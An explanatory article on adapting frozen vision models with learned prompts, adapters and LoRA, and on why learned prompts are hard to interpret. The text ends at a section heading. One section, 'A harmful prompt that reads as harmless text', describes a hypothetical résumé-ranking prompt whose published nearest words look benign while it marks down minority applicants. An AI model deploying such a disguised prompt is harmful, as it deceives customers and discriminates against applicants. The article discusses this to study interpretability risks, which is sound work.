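# Explaining Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Vision Foundation Models, and Why Learned Prompts Are Hard to Interpret

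## How a frozen vision model is adapted, and what counts as an explanation

Parameter-efficient adaptation methods fit a large pre-trained model to a new task by training a small number of added or selected parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. In computer vision, the starting point is usually a vision foundation model, which is a large image model, such as CLIP or DINOv2, pre-trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. The pre-trained network is called the backbone, and it is frozen when training leaves its weights unchanged.

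The main reason to train only a few parameters is to save storage. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so it produces a new copy of the whole network for each task. In *Visual Prompt Tuning*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) counted the parameters needed for 24 image classification tasks. Full fine-tuning needed about 24 times as many as one backbone, while their method, which trains a few added vectors, needed 1.18 times as many, including the shared backbone. For each task, such a method learns a short list of numbers, and nobody can tell what they mean by inspecting them. Gradient descent finds these numbers by adjusting them step by step to reduce the error on the training examples.

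The usual argument for explaining adapted models is that explanations make them more reliable, because a person who knows what a model depends on can find its faults before they do harm. Explanations should also help people make discoveries, since a model trained on medical scans, for example, may have learned a pattern that no specialist has described.

### From patches to a class

Most of the backbones in this literature are vision transformers (ViTs). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to pieces of an image instead of words. An image of H by W pixels is divided into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide. A 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which the network flattens into one vector and multiplies by a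 trained matrix. The result is the patch embedding, the vector that represents the patch from then on. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the paper's three main sizes, the patch embedding also happens to have 768 entries.

Before the first layer, the model adds a trained position embedding to each patch embedding to encode where the patch was in the image. It also adds one extra trained vector to the sequence, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and collects the information needed for classification.

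ViT-Base then passes the sequence through 12 layers, and each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. For attention, the layer multiplies every token by trained matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √D_h),

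where D_h is the length of the query and key vectors, and the output for token i is the sum of all the values v_j, each multiplied by its weight A_ij. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one, so any vector that somebody adds to the sequence takes a share of attention from the others. ViT-Base does this 12 times in parallel in each layer, in separate "heads" with vectors of length 64, and adds the combined result to what the token already was. After the last layer, only the class token's vector goes on to the classification head, a linear layer that turns it into one score per class. A patch can therefore influence the decision only by way of attention.

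### Matching images to text

Unlike a classifier of this sort, CLIP has no fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder (in some versions a ViT) and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Both encoders output vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (N = 32,768), raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and lowers it for the N² − N wrong combinations. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way.

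To classify a picture without further training, one writes a sentence for each class, encodes it as a vector w_i, encodes the picture as f, and computes

p(class i) = exp(cos(w_i, f)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(w_j, f)/τ),

with τ a scaling number that CLIP learned in pre-training. The best CLIP model got 76.2% of ImageNet right this way, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, using none of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

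Here the sentence takes the place of the classifier's weights, so its wording affects accuracy. Using a text prompt such as "A photo of a dog." instead of the bare class name improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%. Some of the reasons are easy to follow, since a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet has classes for both construction cranes and the birds, and "boxer" means a dog in a dataset of pets but could otherwise mean an athlete. Other effects are harder to explain. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that putting "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5% on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, which the meaning of "a" would not lead us to predict.

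### Prompts, adapters and low-rank updates

Zhou and colleagues' answer to all this fiddling with words was to stop using words. CLIP's text encoder turns each of the 49,152 entries in its vocabulary into a vector of 512 numbers, so a text prompt, however clever, can only pick from 49,152 points in that space. Their method, Context Optimization (CoOp), lifts the restriction. The prompt becomes

t = v_1, v_2, …, v_M, class name,

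where each v is a free vector of 512 numbers. Gradient descent sets these vectors from a few labelled images, with the error signal running back through the frozen text encoder. This is a learned prompt: one or more continuous vectors that go into a frozen model alongside its ordinary input. At the default M = 16 it comes to 8,192 numbers, shared by all classes, though a variant trains a separate set for each class. With 16 labelled images per class, the average gain over hand-written prompts on 11 datasets was around 15%, and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, over 45%. The same paper concedes a drawback of continuous prompts, that there is no clear way to see which "words" the vectors have learned.

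On the image side there were never any words to begin with. Visual prompt tuning (VPT), the method of Jia and colleagues, inserts p trained vectors among the patch embeddings of a ViT, next to the class token, which was already a trained vector with no patch behind it. In the shallow version the prompts enter once, before the first layer, and travel through the network with everything else. In the deep version each layer gets its own new set:

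[x_i, –, E_i] = L_i([x_(i−1), P_(i−1), E_(i−1)]),

where L_i is the frozen layer, x the class token, E the patch embeddings and P the prompts. The dash marks the place where the network discards what the old prompts have become. Training also fits a new classification head.

Methods differ in where they place prompts and how they combine them with the rest of the input. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reserves "visual prompting" for methods that alter the image's pixels, for instance with a trained overlay, and "visual prompt tuning" for methods that insert vectors among the tokens. MaPLe, reviewed in *MSGCoOp* (2025), trains prompts in CLIP's text and image encoders together. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects among four ways of combining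 prompts with image tokens at each layer (appending the prompts, adding them to the tokens, rescaling the tokens, or using a separate attention step) and finds that the choice affects accuracy.

Adapters add new components inside the layers and leave the input unchanged. An adapter takes a token's vector h, projects it down to a short vector, applies a nonlinear function, projects it back up and adds the result to h. The projections are the only new weights, but they have to run in sequence with the rest of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, measured a slowdown of 20 to 30% for a mid-sized language model working on one short input at a time.

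Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds a trained correction to a weight matrix that stays frozen. Where the backbone computes W₀x, the adapted model computes

h = W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. BA is the same size as W₀, but its outputs can vary in only r independent directions. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original. Hu and colleagues developed the method for language models and found that a rank of one or two could suffice for matrices of rank 12,288. After training, one can compute W = W₀ + BA once and store it, which removes the slowdown. The adaptation is then no longer a separate part of the running model, whereas a prompt remains a distinct item in the sequence.

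### Small additions, large effects

Fifty prompts of width 768 add 50 × 768 = 38,400 parameters at the input of ViT-Base. Giving each of the 12 layers its own fifty prompts brings the count to 460,800, compared with about 86 million parameters in the backbone. The adapter and LoRA rows below use modest settings and leave out bias terms.

| Addition to ViT-Base | Calculation | Parameters | Share of backbone |
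|---|---|---|---|
| 50 shallow prompts | 50 × 768 | 38,400 | 0.04% |
| 50 deep prompts in each of 12 layers | 12 × 50 × 768 | 460,800 | 0.5% |
| One adapter per layer, squeezing 768 numbers to 12 | 12 × 2 × 768 × 12 | 221,184 | 0.3% |
| LoRA of rank 4 on the query and value matrices | 12 × 2 × 2 × 768 × 4 | 147,456 | 0.2% |

A small addition can greatly improve a frozen model's accuracy, so its effect isn't necessarily small or simple to describe. One group of Jia and colleagues' tasks requires geometric judgement, such as counting objects or estimating distance. A new linear head on the frozen ViT-Base averaged 26.8% accuracy on these tasks, while deep prompts averaged 55.0% and full fine-tuning 47.6%. Even a single prompt per layer, 9,216 numbers in all, stayed competitive with full fine-tuning on these tasks and on ordinary photographs.

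The gain comes from the learned values of the prompts rather than from the head, which is also trained and is often larger. For 200 bird species, the head has 153,600 weights, four times as many as fifty shallow prompts. But when Jia and colleagues inserted prompts with fixed random values and trained only the head, accuracy was about the same as with no prompts.

The mechanism makes the size of the effect less surprising. Every patch can attend to every prompt in every head of a layer, and any change in layer one changes the input to the eleven layers after it. During training, the error signal passes back through the frozen layers to reach the prompts, so their values are fitted to one particular backbone, and there is no reason to expect them to make sense apart from it. When Jia and colleagues switched to a ViT pre-trained by filling in masked parts of images, deep prompts scored only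 26.6% on the geometric tasks, against 53.8% for full fine-tuning. They left the reason as an open question.

*Progressive Visual Prompt Learning with Contrastive Feature Re-formation* (2023) warns that in vision-language models, randomly initialised prompts at each layer are likely to disturb the output badly enough to risk wiping out pre-trained knowledge. According to *Revisiting the Power of Prompt for Visual Tuning* (2024), VPT is not robust to changes in the starting values or number of prompts. This makes prompts harder to interpret, because an interpretation of one trained prompt may not hold after a second training run.

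A larger parameter count also doesn't guarantee a larger benefit. *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (Hergenröther and Orvieto, 2025) compared methods on DTD, a small dataset of textures. On the one backbone with reported counts, pixel-level prompting trained 197,576 parameters and a plain linear classifier trained 48,175. Yet the linear classifier was more accurate on five of the six backbones tested. LoRA also beat full fine-tuning on five of the six. The ranking may not hold beyond this one difficult dataset, but it is a reason not to judge what an adaptation does by its parameter count.

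### Kinds of explanation

Suppose an adapted model labels a photograph "heron", and somebody asks why.

An attribution method gives each part of the input a score, usually drawn as a heat map over the image. The scores may come from attention weights, from gradients (how much the heron score would change if a pixel changed slightly), or from covering parts of the image and running the model again. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) is a gradient-based method for CLIP that produces explanations for both the image and the text. Attribution shows which parts of the image mattered, but not which of their features did, such as the shape of the neck, its colour, or the texture of the feathers.

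Concept-based explanations try to identify what the model responded to. A concept is a property people can name or recognise, such as "wing" or "striped", matched to something inside the model. One tool for finding candidate concepts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. The explanation for the heron might then be that the features for "long neck" and "grey wing" were active. However, a person or an automated method has to name the features, and the names can be wrong.

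A prototype-based explanation can present a concept without naming it. A prototype is a learned vector that represents a concept and is matched to similar image patches. The explanation shows which parts of other photographs resemble a part of this one, and the viewer decides what they have in common.

All of these can be post hoc, meaning that they are produced after training without changing the model. The alternative is interpretability by design, where the model has to compute its answer from parts that people are meant to read, for instance by adding up how strongly a picture matches each heron prototype. This ensures that the prototypes take part in the decision, but they may not mean what people think. A vector taken for "grey wing" may respond just as strongly to grey water. The constraint also places another demand on training, which may reduce accuracy. Post hoc methods avoid that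 loss and work on existing models, but their explanations are separate from the model's computation, so one has to check that they match what the model does.

That check concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation makes sense to people, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose nearly all the herons in the training set stand among reeds, and the adapted model has come to depend on the reeds. It still predicts "heron" when the bird is painted out, but not when the reeds are. A heat map that highlights the beak and neck would make sense to a birdwatcher, so it is plausible, but it is unfaithful. A map that highlights the reeds would look like a mistake, but it would be more useful because it would show what the model depends on.

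Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but testing faithfulness requires interventions such as painting out part of a photograph. The model may then react to the hole itself, because a photograph with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data. With attention maps, it is easy to mistake plausibility for faithfulness. Dosovitskiy and colleagues drew them for the ViT and observed that the model attends to regions that are "semantically relevant for classification", but this judges relevance by a person's idea of what should matter. An attention weight records how much of one token's value went into a sum, while the sum's effect on the class scores also depends on the values themselves and on every later layer.

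### Meaning, internal change and output

When researchers call a prompt interpretable, they may be answering any of three different questions.

One question is what the prompt vector means, that is, whether it corresponds to a word, concept or image region. It may not correspond to any of these, because ordinary training adjusts the prompt only to lower the classification error. Nothing in that process requires the vector to be close to a word's vector or to represent part of a bird.

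One can also explain what the prompt changes inside the model by comparing the attention, internal vectors or active concepts with and without it. This can work even if the prompt vector itself means nothing. Jia and colleagues plotted the class token's final vector for images from three tasks and found that deep prompts let a linear boundary separate the classes without changing any backbone weights. This finding describes the prompts' effect and does not depend on what the individual prompt vectors represent. Such measurements may not explain the accuracy, however. Xiao, Li and colleagues estimated how much information about the image and the label survives at each layer and saw a better balance with their method than with VPT, but they called this empirical evidence "rather than a causal proof" of why accuracy rose.

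The remaining question is why the adapted model gave a particular output for a particular image. In standard CoOp and VPT, the trained prompt is the same for every image, so the prompt alone cannot explain why the model labelled one photograph a heron and the next a stork. The difference must come from the images and how the backbone, prompt and head together process them. A heat map could faithfully show which parts of an image influenced the output, including background such as reeds, without telling the reader what the prompt's fifty vectors mean. The word "a" is the opposite case, because its meaning as a prompt is clear but no one could have predicted its effect on CLIP from that meaning.

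## Reading learned text prompts by their nearest words

The word "a" has an unexplained effect on CLIP, but its meaning is clear. CoOp's learned vectors come without a meaning, although anyone can measure their effect on accuracy. Since they take the place of word vectors, an obvious way to interpret them is to find the vocabulary entry whose vector is closest to each one. This always returns an answer, but two papers from 2021, one on CLIP and one on a language model, provide most of the reasons to distrust it.

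### How CoOp trains its vectors

CoOp keeps CLIP's classification formula but computes each class vector w_i as g(t_i), where g is the frozen text encoder and t_i is the prompt ending in the name of class i. The loss for one training picture is the standard cross-entropy, −log p(correct class), and gradient descent lowers it by adjusting the shared vectors v_1 to v_M.

This loss doesn't tie the vectors to the vocabulary. Two quite different sets of vectors score the same if g turns them into equally useful class vectors, so a task has no single "right" prompt that a lookup could recover. By default, Zhou and colleagues initialized the vectors with small random numbers (mean zero, standard deviation 0.02), so they didn't start near any chosen word either.

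### The words closest to CoOp's vectors

After training, they searched the vocabulary for the entry u whose vector e_u was closest to each learned vector v_m, measured by the Euclidean distance ‖v_m − e_u‖. Many entries are fragments such as "hu", which CLIP uses to build longer words. They published the results for five datasets with 16 vectors each. Here are the entries nearest to the first two vectors for each dataset, with distances in brackets, next to the words they picked out as somewhat relevant to the task.

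| Dataset | First vector | Second vector | Words judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (general photographs) | potd (1.71) | that (1.40) | none named |
| Food101 (dishes) | lc (0.68) | enjoyed (0.53) | enjoyed (0.53) |
| OxfordPets (cats and dogs) | tosc (2.60) | judge (1.26) | fluffy (1.61), paw (1.31) |
| DTD (textures) | boxed (0.94) | seed (1.05) | pretty (0.88) |
| UCF101 (human actions) | meteorologist (1.54) | exe (0.98) | none named |

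"Fluffy" and "paw" fit a dataset of pets, but they are only two of its sixteen words, and the paper names only four relevant words among all eighty. A reader could easily find more. "Potd" is internet shorthand for "photo of the day", which suits ImageNet, and a patient reader could probably find a connection for "meteorologist" too. This is a weakness of the method, because some of the eighty words will always seem to fit to a reader who interprets them loosely. The table doesn't include untrained vectors, which would show how many fitting words turn up by chance.

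The distances don't help much in judging these matches. A random starting vector has a length of about 0.02 × √512 ≈ 0.45, and the learned vector whose nearest word is "fluffy" is more than three times that far from the word. "Enjoyed" is closer to its vector, at 0.53, but we can't tell whether that is close without the distances for untrained vectors.

Zhou and colleagues observed that the words make little sense when strung together. They guessed that the vectors might encode meanings beyond the existing vocabulary, and warned that a vector's meaning need not correlate with its nearest word.

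They also reported that when training starts from the word vectors of "a photo of a", the nearest words afterwards are mostly still those four. Gradient descent changed these vectors for the same purpose as in the random case, even though the nearest words suggest that training did almost nothing. The starting point largely determined which words were nearest, but it made no difference to average accuracy. Over the 11 datasets, prompts of four vectors averaged 72.65% whether they started from the phrase or from random numbers.

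### More hopeful readings

Language model researchers had tried the lookup some months earlier. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained prompts for T5, a family of language models, and listed the five closest words to each prompt vector by cosine similarity. The words in each list had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%", while random vectors gave no such clusters. If a vector started out as the name of a class, that name was often still among its neighbours after training. Words like "science" and "technology" came up often in prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of which concern nature or science.

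These findings suggest that some learned vectors stay near words, and perhaps that the prompt stores the possible answers, but they are weaker evidence about what the vectors do. A word's synonyms and inflections lie close to it, so a coherent list of neighbours shows only that a vector is near some word. A vector that started from a word may also have stayed nearest to it. Lester and colleagues found their prompts hardly readable as sequences, as did Zhou and colleagues.

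In *PRE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise on CLIP with a variant of CoOp that passes the vectors through a small trained network before they reach the text encoder. Most of the words were again hard to interpret. For OxfordPets they got "wild" and "mountain", and suggested that the prompt emphasises such surroundings in the pictures. That would be odd, because the dataset consists of photographs of domestic cats and dogs. "Tail" for a dataset of aircraft is more convincing. But with a different kind of small network, "tail" disappeared and the aircraft words became "nail", "cranl", "mor" and "wound".

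Their best case for a stable reading is DTD, where "consecutive" and "line" appear with both networks and describe textures. However, the two published rows for DTD are identical in all four words and in every distance to four decimal places. Two separately trained networks are very unlikely to match that closely, so one row is probably a copying mistake, and the agreement should not count as evidence.

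### Making a prompt read as any text

The nearest words to a learned prompt are mostly gibberish, but even when they form a sensible sentence, it may not describe what the prompt does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Prompt Waywardness* by producing prompts that do one task but read as a fluent description of another.

They worked with GPT-2, a language model that continues a text, and put the learned vectors in front of the input. Their lookup replaces each vector with the word whose embedding has the highest dot product with it. Their hypothesis is that for any model, task and prompt length there is a small number Δ such that, whatever text of that length one picks, some prompt

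- has a loss on the task within Δ of the best prompt of the same length, and
- reads, word for word, as the chosen text.

The text may be irrelevant to the task or contradict it. To find such prompts, they added a term to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = task loss + γ · ‖p − E(text)‖² / L,

where p is the prompt, E(text) the word vectors of the chosen text, and L the number of positions. The added term pulls every vector towards its assigned word, and γ sets how hard it pulls. With γ = 0 this is ordinary prompt training, which served as the comparison. The main experiments used γ = 0.01, and both kinds of prompt started at the word vectors of the chosen text.

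The model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. The five tasks were sorting film reviews into two grades (SST-2) or five (SST-5), sorting news by topic (AGNews), telling subjective sentences from objective ones (Subj), and predicting what type of answer a question calls for (TREC). Khashabi and colleagues used 32 instructions written for other tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile, a large text corpus, as target texts. They trained a prompt three times for each combination of task and target text, and used word overlap (F1) to score how closely the prompt's reading matched its target. A score of 94% or above typically means that one word is wrong.

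| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, irrelevant text | Relative loss | Word overlap | Relative loss, true definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% | 1.0% |
| SST-5 | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| AGNews | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% | 1.4% |
| Subj | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| TREC | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% | 0.5% |

The paper summarizes these results as an overlap of at least 94% with a relative loss in accuracy of under 2%, though SST-5 is right at the limit and TREC is an exception. The paper suggests that TREC may be a hard task to learn a prompt for. One news-sorting prompt reached 89.2% accuracy and read exactly as an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. A prompt for five-grade film reviews read as a line of C++ that keeps a number between a minimum and a maximum. Its accuracy of 50.5%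 matched the average for the free prompts.

The last column of the table is a control that tests whether a prompt works better if it reads as a correct description of its task. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five true definitions for each task and trained prompts towards those. The average loss was 1.6%, against 1.4% for the irrelevant texts, so being close to a correct description brought no benefit overall. True definitions did better than irrelevant texts on TREC and worse on Subj, but with only five definitions per task, it's hard to conclude much from either result.

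Longer prompts made it much easier to combine high overlap with little loss of accuracy. On AGNews, four-vector prompts that kept their accuracy had less than 60% overlap, presumably because four vectors leave little room to achieve both. With 14 or more vectors, the overlap was close to 100% and the loss was small. Larger models also made this easier. On SST-2, the loss fell from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to 0.2% with the largest (1.5 billion).

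The words do have some effect, though. In all five tasks, instructions for a different task lowered accuracy more than random sentences did. One target sentence about people ended in "passive sheep", and a prompt that read "terrible sheep" instead scored 53.6%, compared with 51.2% for the exact match. "Terrible" is the name of the lowest of the five grades, and it also appeared in the C++ code. This fits what Lester and colleagues saw with class names, and it suggests that a nearest word can reflect the task when nothing forces the prompt towards a different word.

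### Why one reading fits many prompts

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, with vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the learned prompt is (1, 0, t). The prompt's squared distance is t² to the first word and 2 + t² to the second, so the first word is closer for every value of t. The first word also has the higher dot product and cosine similarity with the prompt.

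Suppose the frozen model's next step labels a review positive if the third coordinate, t, is above zero. The prompts (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) then give opposite labels, even though the first word is the nearest to both. Gradient descent can set t to whatever the task needs, and someone who sees only the printed word can't tell what t is.

Neither word in the toy example uses the third coordinate, whereas CLIP has far more vocabulary vectors than dimensions, and they probably leave no direction entirely unused. But the argument doesn't depend on an unused direction. If D is the distance from a word's vector to the nearest other word's vector, then by the triangle inequality every point less than D/2 from the word is closer to it than to any other word. So every point in a ball around the word reads as that word, and a vector can move within that ball along every dimension of the space. In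 a CoOp prompt with 16 vectors, all 8,192 numbers can vary a little without changing the reading.

This proves that many prompts share a reading, but not that they can have different effects, because the ball might be too small to matter. Khashabi and colleagues argue that they can, since the prompt enters before the first layer and a deep network can turn small differences at its input into large ones at its output. Their results on model size are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that a language model receives only word vectors in pre-training, so it never learns about the space between them, and its behaviour there may be very uneven.

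If good prompts exist close to almost any text, it doesn't much matter where the search begins. This would also explain why CoOp performs about equally well whether its prompt starts from random values or from words.

### A harmful prompt that reads as harmless text

Khashabi and colleagues describe how someone could exploit this. In their example, a company sells a learned prompt that makes a language model rank résumés. To reassure customers, the company publishes the prompt's nearest words, which form a sentence about ranking applicants by their qualifications. But the prompt makes the model mark down applicants from a minority group, whether or not the company intended it. A customer who tries it on a few résumés, none from that group, sees nothing wrong.

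The scenario is hypothetical, and the paper includes no experiment with a discriminatory prompt. But its experiments do show the main thing the scenario requires, that a designer can choose a prompt's nearest words and still have the prompt work. A misleading explanation of this kind is worse than none, because a customer who saw only a list of numbers might have tested more carefully.

### How much this rules out

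Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for prompts whose nearest words didn't match their task, starting each prompt at a target text and penalising it for moving away. Their experiment shows that a prompt's nearest words alone can't settle what it does, since prompts for quite different tasks can have the same nearest words. It doesn't show that the nearest words of ordinary prompts are usually misleading, because ordinary training has no such penalty.

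The evidence also doesn't fully establish the hypothesis, which covers any text, model and task. It consists of averages over 62 texts on one family of models, and TREC and the four-vector prompts fit the hypothesis less well. Khashabi and colleagues expect the result to carry over to other architectures that map words to vectors in a similar way. CLIP's text encoder is one of these, and the argument about balls applies directly to its vocabulary. But the GPT-2 results don't show how much accuracy a CLIP prompt would keep while reading as an arbitrary sentence. Pham and colleagues trained prompts of four vectors, the length at which the result was weakest on GPT-2. The closest thing to a demonstration on CLIP is still the remark about "a photo of a".

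The method that fails here matches each vector to its closest word without using the rest of the model. Comparing which concepts are active in CLIP before and after CoOp training doesn't require this matching, and neither does having a language model put a prompt into words. Khashabi and colleagues left open whether a better method could describe continuous prompts in human language.

### What later work has confirmed and qualified

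The clearest confirmation again comes from language models. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained prompts of 256 vectors to make a model imitate a version of itself further trained by reinforcement learning. After training, 84% to 100% of the vectors in each of six models were still nearest to the word they started from. Yet in five of the six models, the vectors had moved far from that word, with a median cosine similarity to it of only 0.25 to 0.34. These prompts resemble the toy prompt (1, 0, 3), whose similarity to its word is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most words are nearly at right angles to any given vector, so a similarity of 0.3 can be enough to make a word the nearest.

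The sixth model, GPT-OSS, is the exception. Its vectors kept almost exactly their original direction (0.999), though they may have changed in length. Yet on mathematics problems its prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the original model's next-word predictions and those of the further-trained version, compared with 2% for the untrained prompt. Looking at which words became more likely, Zhang and colleagues found that the prompt mainly made the model question and check its intermediate results. When they replaced the prompt with a written instruction to do this, the instruction closed at most 2.1% of the gap. So even a fair description of what a prompt does may not reproduce its effect when used as an instruction.

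Patel and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a reading. It should be faithful, which here means that the nearest words capture what the vectors do, and scrutable, meaning that a person can make sense of the words. One can test faithfulness by feeding the nearest words back into the model in place of the vectors. They report that doing so loses the whole gain from training. Even a perfectly faithful reading may not be scrutable. They also ran a method that searches for prompts made of actual words, so no nearest-word lookup is needed. To classify film reviews as positive or negative, it found "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which gave 81% accuracy. When they rewarded the search for more natural wording, the prompt became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" and accuracy fell to 71%. These were small models, but the example shows that a prompt made entirely of English words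 can still give a reader no explanation of how it works.

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill's *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) cites the unreliability of nearest words as a known result and as the reason for training a separate model to describe prompts. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports an exception in one vision-language model, where replacing each trained vector with its nearest word or image patch preserved most of the benefit. Patel and colleagues' prompts had failed this check.

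## Visual prompt tuning, where there are no words to look up

A nearest-word lookup at least returns an answer for CoOp's vectors, but VPT puts its vectors into an image encoder, which has no vocabulary to search. A short formula can still describe exactly the whole effect of a visual prompt within one attention layer. The formula also helps in judging the attention maps that researchers have offered as explanations of visual prompts.

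### Shallow and deep prompts, step by step

In VPT-Shallow, the version with a single set of p prompts, the first layer receives 197 + p vectors: the class token, 196 patch embeddings and the prompts. Every layer computes queries, keys and values for the prompts as it does for the other tokens, then passes on the updated prompts.

VPT-Deep replaces the prompts at every layer, so each prompt affects the model's output only through the key and value it supplies to the other tokens in its own layer. Jia and colleagues note that inserting these keys and values directly into the layer after training gives the same result with less time and memory.

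The number of prompts is the one extra setting, and Jia and colleagues chose it for each task from 1, 5, 10, 50, 100 and 200, using held-out images. These are the average accuracies on a ViT-Base that had learned to classify ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet:

| Tasks | New head only | VPT-Shallow | VPT-Deep | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fine-grained tasks (birds, flowers, dogs, cars) | 79.3% | 84.6% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
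| 7 sets of ordinary photographs | 68.9% | 76.8% | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| 4 specialised sets (medical, satellite) | 77.2% | 79.7% | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| 8 geometric tasks (counting, distance) | 26.8% | 47.0% | 55.0% | 47.6% |

VPT-Deep beat full fine-tuning on 20 of the 24 tasks, which was unexpected because prompt tuning in language models had at best matched full fine-tuning. But the advantage depends on the amount of training data. The last 19 tasks in the table have only 1,000 training images each. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Facing the Elephant in the Room*, reran these tasks and found VPT ahead on 16. When they increased the training set from 400 to 20,000 images on twelve of the datasets, full fine-tuning eventually overtook VPT on nine.

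### Why these prompts are harder to read than CoOp's

A shallow visual prompt is inserted among patch embeddings, and there is no fixed list of patches to compare it with. One could instead try to invert the patch embedding. In ViT-Base it is a 768 by 768 matrix, so if it has an inverse, each shallow prompt corresponds to one 16 by 16 square of colour values. But training doesn't keep those values within the range of real colours or make the square look like part of a picture. When Jia and colleagues trained shallow prompts as pixels that pass through the embedding step, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 6.9%.

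A visual prompt also has no location in the image, because the model adds position embeddings to the patches before inserting the prompts.

Deep prompts are harder still to interpret. A prompt in layer eight sits among vectors that seven layers have already transformed, so comparing it with patch embeddings would make little sense, and it has no particular connection to the prompt with the same number in layer seven. *Semantic Hierarchical Prompt Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) criticises VPT-Deep for neglecting semantic connections between layers, and both versions of VPT for lacking an explicit mechanism to extract the features that distinguish classes. Separate prompts for each layer may not be necessary, since Jia and colleagues found that using the same prompts in every layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the default. But a shared prompt is no easier to interpret,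 because each layer multiplies it by different key and value matrices.

Jia and colleagues also tried to give the prompts a meaning from the start. They ran the training images through the frozen model, averaged the final class-token vectors for each class, and used these averages as the initial prompts. Random starting values worked best overall, and the class averages came close only on the photographs and the specialised images. Starting from class summaries therefore gave no advantage, so there is little reason to expect successful prompts to become such summaries during training. Later variants link the prompts to the classes during training. One of them, DA-VPT, described in the survey by Xiao and colleagues, aligns the distribution of the prompts with the meanings of the classes.

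### What a prompt does inside one attention layer

Take one attention head and one token i, say the class token. Write s_ij for q_i · k_j / √D_h, the score that goes into the softmax. Let O_i be the sum of exp(s_ij) over the ordinary tokens (the patches and the class token), and P_i the same sum over the prompts. The head's output for token i is then

(Σ_ordinary exp(s_ij) v_j + Σ_prompts exp(s_ij) v_j) / (O_i + P_i).

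Now let λ_i = P_i / (O_i + P_i), the share of token i's attention that goes to the prompts. Splitting the fraction in two gives

output_i = (1 − λ_i) h_i + λ_i u_i.

Here h_i is the attention-weighted average of the ordinary tokens' values, which is exactly what the head would output without prompts, and u_i is the same kind of average over the prompts' values. In *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived this form for prefix tuning, which trains extra keys and values in every layer of a language model. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) derives it for prompt tuning as well.

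To see the sizes involved, suppose all 197 ordinary tokens score 0. Each contributes exp(0) = 1, so O = 197.

| Prompts in the layer | P | λ |
|---|---|---|
| One, scoring 0 | 1 | 1/198 ≈ 0.005 |
| One, scoring 5 | 148.4 | 148.4/345.4 ≈ 0.43 |
| Fifty, scoring 0 | 50 | 50/247 ≈ 0.20 |
| Fifty, scoring 5 | 7,421 | 7,421/7,618 ≈ 0.97 |

A single prompt that scores no higher than a patch hardly changes the output, while one that scores 5 supplies over 40% of it. Many copies of a prompt can make up for a low score, since fifty copies act like a single prompt whose score is higher by ln 50 ≈ 3.9. This may be why Jia and colleagues found that repeating one vector within a layer worked as well as inserting it once, or slightly better.

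The prompts stay the same for every photograph, but λ varies because the scores depend on queries that come from the image. If a prompt's key matches the queries of water patches but not those of feathers, λ could be 0.43 for the water patches and 0.005 for the feathers. Each token has its own λ in each head and layer, so ViT-Base computes 197 × 12 × 12 = 28,368 of them for one photograph. A full description of what a learned prompt does would have to cover all these values and how they vary between images.

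### What this form can and cannot change

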